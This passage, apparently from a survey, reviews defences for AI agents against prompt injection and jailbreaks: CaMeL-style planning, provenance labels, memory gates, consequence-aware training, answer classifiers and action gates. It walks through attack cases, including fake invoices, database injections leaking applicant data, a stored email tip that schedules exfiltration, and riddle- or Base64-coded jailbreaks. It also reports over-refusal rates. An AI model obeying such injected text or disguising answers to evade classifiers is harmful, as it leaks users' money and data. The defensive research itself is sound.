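With policies on, no attack succeeded in any completed run. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested adapted CaMeL code on the whole benchmark. All 629 attacks failed, and the agent completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks. All three teams were presenting rival systems, so they had less reason to tune CaMeL than their own work. But they agree that CaMeL is very secure and leaves most tasks undone, partly because some tasks require what the policies forbid, such as paying a bill described in a file.

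Much of the security comes from the split between the models. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would contain. For example, an attacker cannot make a program written to summarise last month's spending send a payment. Policies matter for the other 47 pairings, in which the plan already includes a step that the attacker could misuse.

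Two attacks that were supposed to be impossible still succeeded when the policies were off. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner had no access to the file, so it wrote a loop that ran the matching tool for each instruction in the file. Whoever wrote the file could then choose the agent's actions despite the split.

### Letting some outside data through

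Garby and colleagues' own agent, RANDORI, lets the planner endorse a value, which means treating it as trusted even though it came from an untrusted source. The planner decides this while writing the program, before outside text can influence it. Because Ana asked it to pay the bill, it might endorse the amount and account number in the invoice. With its policies on, RANDORI completed 36 of 48 banking tasks on GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL.

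Attacks succeeded in two of RANDORI's 1,296 attacked runs across three models. Both times, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill in a file, and the attacker had replaced the bill with a fake one. According to Garby and colleagues, the same case was one of only two successful injections in CaMeL's original tests, and CaMeL's designers consider it outside the threats they set out to stop. A source label cannot help here, because the real bill and the fake one arrive by the same route and carry the same label.

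Endorsing a value is less risky when it has few possible settings. If the second model must sort an email into one of eight categories, a malicious email can influence the choice, but the attacker gets at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of control, which is not enough to specify an account number.

Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, drops the requirement to plan everything in advance. The agent can read, act and read again, but reading untrusted text lowers its privileges to those of the text's source. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the Slack tasks, compared with CaMeL's 4 to 6, but took about three times as long.

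Zhou and colleagues also tested the policies in a way that did not depend on how well an attack was worded. Every model had resisted all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks even with policies off, so those attacks could not show whether the policies worked. Whenever a model inside ELBA received an injected text, the researchers therefore replaced its whole prompt with that text, so that it carried out the attacker's instructions. With policies off, between 16% and 42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies on, none succeeded in 735 runs on each of four models. This is better evidence than a low success rate against any list of attacks, because better wording could only take over the model, which the test had already done. To succeed, an attacker would have to find a mistake in the labels or the policies.

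Another option is to ask a person whenever a policy would block an action. In FIDES, the system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the planner chooses one action at a time while untrusted text stays hidden behind variables. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) added a planner that uses the labels to look for a route that needs fewer approvals. On OpenAI's o4-mini, the paper's measure of human intervention fell from 36.8 to 19.2, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 75.7% to 73.2%.

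Before the program runs, software by Nikolaou and colleagues maps every path it could take and checks each one against the policies. If a path breaks a policy, the planner receives that path as a counterexample and tries to repair the program. This saves the agent from working through a long task only to have a policy block the last step.

### How labels get lost

A label protects Ana only while it stays attached to the data. Garby and colleagues found several places where CaMeL's interpreter lost labels. In one, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made the value count as trusted. In another, a program used a secret, such as an account balance, to decide whether to change a variable. The interpreter marked the variable as secret only if the program changed it, even though leaving it unchanged also revealed something about the balance.

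Programming-language researchers have known about the second problem since the 1970s. Garby and colleagues responded to it by proving their own interpreter correct, while CaMeL has no comparable proof. Garby and colleagues' computer-checked theorem implies that, unless the program endorses something, changing the untrusted inputs cannot change any result labelled as trusted, except by affecting whether the program finishes.

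Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies. A coordinator took the user's request, a second agent read a database, and a third sent messages. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained an injected instruction to send the same data to an outside email address. The database agent and the coordinator both kept the injected text away from their planners. But the coordinator then wrote the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the injection and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

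Peters-Gill and colleagues propose giving agents two channels between them, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data keeps its labels when it passes from one agent to another. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with the two channels. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence.

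The same experiments suggest that stronger models lose less from having to plan without seeing untrusted data. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Keeping the labels on data passed between agents lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two.

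An email might lead an agent to choose one action over another without any of the email's words appearing in either action, which leaves no copied text for a label to follow. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes 40 test cases of such indirect influence. FIDES detected the influence in 17 of them, while NeuroTaint, which is designed to trace influence through the model as well as the program, detected it in 37. CaMeL avoids much of this problem by keeping the planner from reading untrusted text.

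### Labels inside the network

In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) build source labels into the model itself. The surrounding program still assigns the labels, so an attacker cannot forge them by writing cleverer text. Each token gets one of four labels: operator instructions, model output, trusted content (including the user's messages), or untrusted outside text.

In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, each token takes in information from earlier tokens, and an attention score determines how much it takes from each. Normally the score compares a vector **q** for the token doing the reading with a vector **k** for the token it reads. The provenance-aware transformer adds a term that depends only on the two tokens' labels, *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ:

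score = **q**ᵢ·**k**ⱼ / √*d* + B(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

*d* is the number of entries in each vector. When training on injections begins, B is strongly negative wherever a token in the model's output or the user's text would attend to untrusted text, and zero everywhere else. The network exponentiates scores to get weights, so a value of −5, for example, would cut an untrusted token's weight relative to the others by a factor of about 150.

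Zhang, Huang and Gu adapted four existing models, one with 360 million parameters and three with 7 or 8 billion, and trained them on general instructions and then on about 60,000 further examples, 24,000 of which contained injections. On three test sets with new tasks and new styles of attack, covering text classification and mathematics, injections succeeded at most 0.05% of the time. Models trained on the same data without the labels did about as well on familiar attacks, but up to 17.8% of the new attacks succeeded against them. Setting B to zero in the finished models raised the attack success rates on the new tests to between 12% and 98%, so the reduced attention provided most of the protection. Even attacks optimised with full access to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded less than 2% of the time, compared with about 50% on the original model.

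The team also put jailbreak prompts in the untrusted channel, though the training had included none. The original 7- and 8-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers to between 8% and 41% of these prompts, and the adapted models gave none. This is good evidence that a source label can protect against an unfamiliar kind of harm. But we can infer little from it about ordinary jailbreaks, because those would carry the user's label and the model would treat them as the user's instructions.

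A more serious limitation is that the experimenters assigned labels more precisely than a mail program could. In the training examples, they marked only the injected text as untrusted and the document around it as trusted. A mail program would label all of Ana's invoice as untrusted because the whole email came from outside, and the model would then give little weight to the amount due. The same problem would affect the installation steps in a README.

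Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that the design suppresses useful text as thoroughly as it suppresses injections. They suggest dividing outside sources into finer categories, or suppressing doubtful ones less and adding a detector. Their usefulness test does not measure this loss, because its 805 general requests do not depend on untrusted documents. In that test, a judge preferred the adapted model's answer to the original's between 43% and 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

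### Text that waits in memory

Some agents run continuously and store what they read, so they can act on an attacker's text weeks later. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) examines this risk in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles its owner's messages, memory and scheduled jobs. In the paper's main example, a stranger emails a tip about a daily "health check" for the owner's computer. The agent saves a summary of the tip in its memory, including the stranger's web address. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email, and the agent schedules a job that reports to that address.

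The owner asked for the job, and the stranger has sent nothing since the first email. OpenClaw surrounds outside text with markers and a warning to the model. In 19 of 20 trials that included both the warning and the saved note, a leading reasoning model scheduled the job with the stranger's address.

Maloyan and Namiot propose a gate outside the model. The memory note inherits the email's label, and so does anything the model writes after reading the note, so rewording the tip does not remove its origin. For an action *a* on the gate's list, the rule is roughly:

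allow *a* if L(*x*) ⊆ S for every *x* that may have influenced *a*, or if the owner approved exactly *a*

The gate treats everything that has entered the model's context since the session began as a possible influence. It blocks the health-check job because the note's label leads back to the stranger's email. The owner can still approve the job through a separate device that the model cannot control. The approval works only once, for one action and one destination, so an attacker cannot reuse it for a different address.

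Maloyan and Namiot prove that the gate allows nothing else, given seven assumptions. Three are that every read and write passes through the gate's checkpoints, that the model cannot edit labels, and that the program can list everything that entered the context. The other four are that no one can forge, reuse or alter an approval. An add-on that accessed files without passing a checkpoint would break the guarantee, so they also require a sandbox around the agent. Their demonstration covers five of the ten checkpoints, and they have not deployed the gate or tested it against adaptive attackers.

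This rule could be a heavy burden on users. Once Ana's assistant has read a stranger's email, she must approve every action on the list for the rest of the session, including the payment she asked for. Maloyan and Namiot plan to measure how much this interferes with ordinary work. If people stop reading permission prompts, a risk raised in UT Austin's slides, the gate would still enforce the rule, but Ana's approval would be a much weaker safeguard.

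### Choosing which actions to guard

A label records where a value came from, but developers still have to decide when that matters. CaMeL's developers need a policy for payments, which can do damage, but not for starring messages. If they forget to write one for the tool that changes the postal address on Ana's electricity account, a stranger still can't add an address change to a plan. But if Ana asks the assistant to update her address from an email, nothing stops a false address from going through.

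Maloyan and Namiot's list covers actions whose effects reach beyond the agent, outlast the session or change something that another party will later read. Examples include sending messages, running commands, installing skills and changing the schedule. The list is already a rough test of consequences, made once for each kind of action instead of each time the agent acts. The gate refuses any unlisted action that changes stored data. This is a cautious way to handle unfamiliar tools, but developers must keep the list up to date.

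Policies are much harder to write for an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking. A tool for sending money has an obvious purpose, but a click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add new actions to these plans, but a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site, because the plan already included a step for closing cookie notices. They could not write a policy against this, since the permitted click and the harmful one were the same action. Instead,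 they checked the screenshot against the page's code and used a second model as another check, and they designed attacks that exploit weaknesses in both.

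## The case for training models to reason about what would follow

Source labels cannot stop Ana's request for forged arrears notices, because the request really comes from her. Even with a higher-ranking rule against forgery, the model would have to recognise a forgery when Ana calls it a template or a prop for a play. Many jailbreaks similarly change how a request is described but leave the result much the same.

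People who favour a consequence-based defence argue that developers should train models to consider what an action would cause, because the harms worth preventing are fewer and change more slowly than the ways an instruction can arrive. Attackers can word a request in endless ways, and new channels appear whenever developers connect agents to more tools. Sending money to a thief causes the same loss whether the instruction came in an email, a calendar entry or a poem, so a model that understood the loss would not need to have seen attacks written as poems in training.

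*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) supports this argument with an early explanation of jailbreaks. It pointed out that models learn to read many forms of input during general training, while safety training covers far fewer. Models of the time could read Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, and would sometimes answer a harmful request in Base64 that they refused in plain English. Larger models understand more such forms, so the gap could grow with scale, and developers who add the missing forms to safety training one at a time will always have more to add.

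### Risky wording and risky outcomes

In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) call the underlying fault consequence-blindness. They give each request two scores, *s* for whether its wording sounds risky and *o* for whether answering it would do harm. When the scores agree, a model can get the right answer from the wording alone, so the mismatched cases are more informative. A model that answers when *s* = 0 and *o* = 1 has been jailbroken by harmless-sounding wording. A model that refuses when *s* = 1 and *o* = 0 is over-refusing, as when it won't explain how to "kill" a Python process.

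To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote 150 groups of four requests on subjects such as finance, biotechnology and lockpicking. Each request has a background sentence that controls how risky it sounds and a question that controls what an answer would bring about. Among the twelve open models they tested, those that refused fewer harmless requests mostly answered more harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B had a jailbreak rate of 22% and an over-refusal rate of 43%. A Llama model of the same size, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, had rates of 84% and 9%.

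The models seem to contain information about harmful outcomes that they don't fully use. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, using only requests whose wording and outcome agreed, then tested it on requests where the two didn't match. It identified harmful outcomes almost perfectly in the middle layers, but its accuracy fell again in the later layers, closer to the model's output. If the information is already there, training may only need to make the model use it when deciding how to respond.

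Wu and colleagues built a training set of 4,000 examples, CS-Chain-4k, to do this. They gathered harmful and harmless prompts, had a larger Qwen model reason about the consequences of answering each one, and kept only prompts with at least one response that a separate model judged safe. For comparison, they also trained on the same prompts with ordinary safety reasoning, and then with the reasoning removed. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Lower is better in every row.

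| Test | Original model | Answers only | Ordinary safety reasoning | Consequence reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion attacks that succeed | 72.8% | 37.3% | 42.2% | 35.3% |
| Suffix attacks that succeed | 76.0% | 43.3% | 36.3% | 37.3% |
| Prefix attacks that succeed | 84.2% | 17.8% | 37.3% | 28.8% |
| Jailbreak rate on the 600 requests | 60.6% | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.7% |
| Over-refusal rate on the 600 requests | 26.0% | 68.8% | 55.0% | 53.2% |

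Persuasion attacks repackage a harmful request as a reasonable one, so they are the fairest test of consequence reasoning. It did better against them than the other methods, but its margin over ordinary safety reasoning is small, and the error ranges overlap (35.3 ± 3.5 against 42.2 ± 6.0). It brought no gain against suffix attacks, which append irrelevant text. Training on answers alone worked better against prefix attacks, which put special text in front of the request. Wu and colleagues report using a much larger model to write the consequence reasoning than the ordinary safety reasoning, so part of any advantage could come from the stronger model.

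On a second model, Mistral-7B, attacks succeeded much less often after training on consequence reasoning than after training on ordinary safety reasoning (33.3% against 50.2% for suffix attacks, and 6.0% against 38.3% for prefix attacks). Training on answers alone stopped even more attacks, but that model then answered only 41.9% of a separate set of harmless requests containing alarming words, compared with 67.9% after consequence reasoning. The main benefit of consequence reasoning may therefore be fewer needless refusals than training on answers alone, for a similar level of protection. However, on the 600 requests, the trained Qwen model still refused harmless questions about twice as often as the original did. We would not expect that of a model that had stopped reacting to wording.

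### Scoring the answer

OpenAI moved its safety training towards outcomes with GPT-5. Earlier models such as o3 learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how brittle this was with two questions about igniting firework material from a distance. Both call for the same technical details, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other sounds slightly more like a plan. o3 answered the engineering version in full and refused the other. When GPT-5 answered the engineering version, it withheld the details and suggested safety standards and manufacturers' data instead.

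In the reinforcement-learning stage of this method, called safe-completions, one grader gives each response a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, with lower scores for more serious violations. Another gives a helpfulness score *h*, also between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose full instructions for something dangerous score *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, a bare refusal scores *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, and a general explanation with safer alternatives scores *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the explanation. The model can give this answer without deciding whether the user is malicious. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity to count a response as unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act.

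The user's intent still matters. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should, under the policy, refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. Both graders also see the prompt, so they take the request into account when they judge the answer.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, one using safe-completions and the other refusals, and ran them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completions version was safer on prompts whose intent was unclear and about as safe on the rest, apart from slightly more violations on openly malicious requests for illegal help. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of its answers safe,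 compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those two models differ in more than their safety training, but the controlled pair showed the same shift on the general prompts. This is an advantage over a yes-or-no verdict, because an attacker who gets past the safety training may get a less harmful answer.

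However, the prompts came from everyday use, and nobody revised them to defeat the new training. The results show that a model can handle unclear intent better, which is a common form of jailbreak, but they are weak evidence that it could withstand a persistent attacker. Some work also keeps the refusal boundary. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations as it answers, adding explanations and constructive alternatives to its refusals without changing what it refuses.

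### Harms that nobody mentions

Some dangerous requests contain no sign of danger. Suppose Ana sends a photograph of a windowless room and asks how to heat it with the barbecue in the corner. She means no harm and nobody has tampered with her message, but following a helpful answer could poison her with carbon monoxide. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 455 pictures, each paired with an innocent question, where the danger lies in what would happen next.

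GPT-5.1 failed to identify the hazard in 34.5% of cases. When Wen and colleagues rewrote the questions to state a malicious purpose, it failed in only 1.5%. When they used the original questions but gave the model a written safety policy for the relevant type of harm, it failed in 7.7%. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences but did not do so unprompted. The failure rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers kept cases that leading models had got wrong.

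Their training method, consequence-aware policy optimisation, tries to make the behaviour seen with the policy automatic. The model writes several answers to each question, and a reward model scores them as a group. The training program then goes through each answer token by token, comparing how likely the model was to write that token with and without the safety policy *C* in its input:

*r*ₜ = log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *C*) − log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

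Here *a*ₜ is the token and *s*ₜ is everything before it. A positive *r*ₜ means that the policy makes the token more likely, as it might for the word "ventilation" in an answer about the barbecue. The program normalises the answer's reward and the token values, giving *R̂* and *r̂*ₜ, and combines them:

*A*ₜ = *R̂* × (1 + λ · sgn(*R̂*) · *r̂*ₜ)

The result, *A*ₜ, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages the token. With λ = 0.5, training encourages a token with *r̂*ₜ = 1 by 1.5 units in a good answer (*R̂* = 1) and discourages it by only 0.5 units in a bad one (*R̂* = −1). Training therefore concentrates on the parts of an answer that reflect the policy, so a warning gets more credit than the stock apology before it.

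After this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to identify the hazard in 7.3% of cases, down from 82.6%, and Qwen3-VL-4B in 5.7%, down from 67.5%. Training Qwen3-VL-4B on two standard sets of preferred and rejected answers raised its failure rate, to 69.0% with one set and 78.7% with the other. But the comparison favours the new method, because 1,583 of its 6,583 training examples came from the same process that produced the test. Every test case also contains a hazard, so a model that warned about everything would score well.

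Results on two existing benchmarks are better evidence that the skill transfers. The share of safe answers from the Qwen2.5 model rose from 34% to 88% on one and from 66% to 90% on the other, and its answers stayed about as useful or became more useful. However, the written policies cover six known categories of harm, from violence to privacy, so the tests show that a model can find new instances of these harms but not whether it would recognise a kind of harm that the policies don't cover.

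### Reading the request or the answer

If harm is easier to recognise than the wordings that lead to it, checking the answer should work better against new jailbreaks than checking the request. Anthropic's classifiers, separate models that screen a conversation, allow a fairly direct comparison. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a list of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained one classifier to read requests and another to read answers as the model writes them.

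On a sample of prompts that people had written to break an earlier version, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training. Adding the request classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the reduction came from reading requests, which counts against the view that wording is a useless guide. But there is no figure for the answer classifier alone, so we cannot tell how much it would have stopped by itself.

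Sharma and colleagues also tried 5,681 jailbreak attempts with disguises that they had left out of the training data. The answer classifier did better on these than on attacks with familiar disguises. They suggest that a new disguise changes the request but may still lead to a familiar-looking answer, as supporters of consequence-based training would predict. Their other explanation is that the unfamiliar jailbreaks tended to make the model's answers worse, and the poor answers may have looked suspicious to the classifier.

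Attackers then learned to disguise the answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreaks that get a model to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words or to answer in riddles. Someone who knows the code can still use the answer, but a classifier that sees only the answer does not flag it. This complicates Li and Zhao's claim that the harm in an answer depends only on the output, because the same sentence can be harmless or dangerous depending on a code agreed earlier in the conversation.

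Anthropic's remedy was a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries with the older pair of classifiers and two in 226,000 with the new one, about half the rate, though two is too few for a precise comparison. A later version also used signals from inside the model being protected. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in it, and none of their attacks obtained detailed answers to all eight target questions. In a trial on real traffic, this version flagged only 0.05% of queries.

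Disguising an answer also makes it less useful to the attacker, because the model becomes less accurate. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. The classifiers' success is therefore strong evidence that judging outcomes can protect against determined jailbreakers, provided the judge can see the context. But the harms were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which experts can describe in advance, whereas nobody could list everything that might go wrong in Ana's mailbox.

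### From answers to actions

Safe answers do not guarantee safe tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, then tried to jailbreak them into misusing private data. One model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while calling tools to retrieve patient records and export a document. The models still produced 219 such contradictions when the system prompt told them to check authorisation before every call. The design included about 4,500 jailbreak runs for each system prompt.

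These failures are not all of the same kind. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the refusal in the model's final message, after all its tool calls, so a model that looked up the records and then declined to pass them on would count as contradicting itself. But a developer who tested only the final messages would have missed the retrieval in every case. The wording of the system prompt also changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model, which suggests that few of the models judged the effects of the calls consistently.

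Similarly, when Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned models on successful attacks, the improvement did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to code. Results from chat are therefore most likely to transfer where the agent's task is to produce something harmful in itself, such as Ana's forged notices. They are less informative about payments or deletions, where the harm depends on facts that may not appear in the call and the model has to predict how the action would change the world.

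### Estimating the impact of an action

An impact estimate is a prediction of how much, and how reversibly, an action would change the world. Researchers on reinforcement learning wanted such estimates long before language agents existed, because they could not list every vase a robot should avoid breaking. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed measuring how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Let *Q*ᵢ(*a*) be how well the agent could achieve goal *i* after taking action *a*, and *Q*ᵢ(∅) how well it could do so after doing nothing. With *R*(*a*) as the reward for the task itself, the agent maximises:

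*R*(*a*) − λ · Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(∅)| / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(∅)

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to clear her inbox, which is worth 5 points whether it archives or deletes the messages. If the assistant does nothing now, two other goals are worth 10 and 6 points: finding a tax receipt and answering an old letter from a tenant. Archiving makes the receipt slightly harder to find, which lowers the 10 to 9. Deleting the messages reduces both values to zero. With λ = 8, archiving scores 5 − 8 × 1/16 = 4.5, and deleting scores 5 − 8 × 16/16 = −3. The assistant therefore archives the messages, although nobody told it that receipts matter.

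Ana need not care about the other goals. In small simulated worlds, even randomly chosen goals discouraged many kinds of damage, because destroying something usually makes many goals harder to reach. The formula also penalises gains, which discourages an agent from acquiring more power than its task requires. A program can calculate these values in a small simulated world, but it has no comparable way to calculate them for an agent with access to email and a bank. The penalty also poorly distinguishes wanted payments from unwanted ones, because 240 euros leave Ana's account either way.

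Recent work on language agents mostly addresses the narrower question of whether someone could undo an action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's beliefs from the changes it has made in the world. A program can always reset the beliefs by cutting back the context, but it can only partly reverse the changes. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort tool calls into five classes, from R0 (read-only calls) to R4 (calls such as those that send information to outsiders). A call belongs in R1 only if the earlier state has been saved in full, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

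They applied these classes to records of earlier agent runs. They could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and their rules would have required approval for that action in all 29. A simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have done so in 18. The other 11 would have required approval only because the finer rules treat visiting a web page as a possible leak of private data. Both approaches would have required approval about 1.6 times per harmless run, so the finer classes did not reduce interruptions.

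Classifying actions takes more judgement than it may seem. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, his ratings matched the draft labels for only 75. Undoing an action can also cause damage. In the researchers' experiments, restoring a file from a backup returned it to exactly its earlier state but erased edits that someone else had made since. A model asked whether Ana's assistant can safely change a shared document would need to predict what her colleagues will do before she notices a mistake.

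Other systems estimate more than a class. *POLAR* (2026) works out a sequence of steps that would reverse a tool call and presents it for inspection before the call runs. *CASEL* (2026) multiplies the estimated probability *p* that a step is wrong by the estimated cost *c* of the error. A 1% chance of misdirecting 5,000 euros and a 50% chance of misdirecting 100 euros both give a risk of 50. Reversibility then limits how the agent may proceed. The agent can try out a reversible change in a sandbox, but not an irreversible commitment. An injection that convinced the agent that the thief's account was the right one could still lower *p* when it should rise.

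### Do predictions make agents safer?

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from a language model that predicts the effects of their next action. In one condition, agents could choose whether to consult the predictions. In another, the surrounding program checked each eligible action and sent it back for revision if the predicted effects were bad. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 on a set of digital office tasks. "Safety" measures how well the agent stayed within limits on tools, resources and information.

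| Agent | Measure | No predictions | Optional predictions | Required checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Safety | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Task completion | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Safety | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Task completion | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Safety | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Task completion | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

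Required checks improved safety on these tasks for every agent, while optional predictions made two of the agents less safe. In simulated household tasks, the required checks raised the share of tasks that Gemini-3.7-Flash completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33%, but lowered GLM's from 28% to 21%. The checks used about six times as many tokens on the office tasks.

Part of the trouble is that several models became much worse at detecting risks beyond the next action, which high overall accuracy could hide because most actions are harmless. Better predictions may not be enough, however. Running each action in a sandbox and reporting the real result gave a safety score of 84.7, no better than the ordinary predictions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the content of Qwen's predictions with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by 3.5 points and its task completion fell by 10.5. Some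 of the apparent benefit of foresight must therefore come from interrupting the agent and making it try again.

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based on another simulated household. Much of the value of imagining an outcome came from restating what the agent already knew, and an agent that trusted an optimistic simulation could attempt impossible actions. The paper also warns that an attacker could steer an agent's choices by writing imagined outcomes for it.

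These experiments mostly add predictions to existing models, so they do not rule out better results from training. Zhao and colleagues describe JANUS, a system that trains risk prediction and safety judgement together, rewarding each prediction by how much it helps the judgement that follows.

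## The case for checking actions before they run

Better training makes an agent propose harmful actions less often, and an action gate is meant to catch those it still proposes. Supporters of gates assume that someone will eventually deceive the agent, however well its developers trained it.

OpenAI made this argument in March 2026, in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*. Early injections were blunt commands, such as instructions to AI agents that someone added to a Wikipedia article. The most effective attacks on real products now resemble social engineering, in which a con artist manipulates people with a plausible story. OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up about a company restructuring and includes an assurance that the assistant is authorised to pass on an employee's details. In testing,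 the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new-employee process.

According to OpenAI, filters that sort incoming text into malicious and ordinary usually miss fully developed attacks like this one, though many security advisers recommend them. The email looks suspicious only to someone who knows its claims are false, so the filter has to detect a lie, often without the relevant facts.

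OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived, and others will make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some lies to succeed, so its software caps each customer's refunds to limit the loss. Ana could similarly cap her assistant's payments at 300 euros a month, though a thief could still take the 240 euros meant for the electricity company.

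### Guarding the dangerous capability

OpenAI combines this view with source-sink analysis, an older method from software security. An attacker needs a way to influence the agent (a source) and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (a sink). For Ana's assistant, a stranger's email is a source and the payment tool is a sink. The assistant has to read mail, so Ana cannot remove the source, but she can require a check before the payment tool runs.

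Most of the attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT are attempts to send private information from a conversation to a third party. Opening a web page can send it, because a web address can contain data and the site's owner can record every address visitors request. OpenAI's safeguard, Safe Url, is meant to catch cases where training has failed and the agent is about to open such an address.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that runs before the agent opens a link. The software looks up the exact address in an index compiled by a web crawler, a program that explores public pages and has no access to anyone's conversations. If the crawler has already found the address, it is unlikely to contain Ana's secrets, and the agent may open it. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or Ana sees a warning and decides whether to open the link.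 According to the article, a list of trusted sites would not be enough, because a trusted site can redirect the visitor elsewhere and a strict list would cause so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

Safe Url checks the origin of the outgoing address rather than the origin of the instruction, so it does not need to find the text that persuaded the agent. It also interrupts some harmless requests. OpenAI tells users that a link to a car search may reveal that they live in London, and that ChatGPT asks about every link to sites whose owners do not want them catalogued. The guarantee covers only data in the address, so the page may still contain lies or further injections.

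### What each kind of gate examines

Safe Url guards one capability. Gates for more general agents differ mainly in what they look at.

| Gate | What it examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Which files, sites or amounts an action involves | Cannot tell good uses of a permitted resource from bad ones |
| User confirmation | Whatever the prompt shows, plus the person's knowledge of what they wanted | People stop reading |
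| Model reviewer | The proposed action and the user's request, sometimes with more context | Can misjudge the request or the action |
| Trial run | The effects of the action in a sandbox | Many actions, such as payments, have no trial run |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the fixed limits on Codex, its coding agent. Network access is off by default, and the operating system usually confines the agent to the current project. Because the operating system enforces these limits, instructions in an email can't remove them. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that each new capability must be configured, and that a task requiring the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

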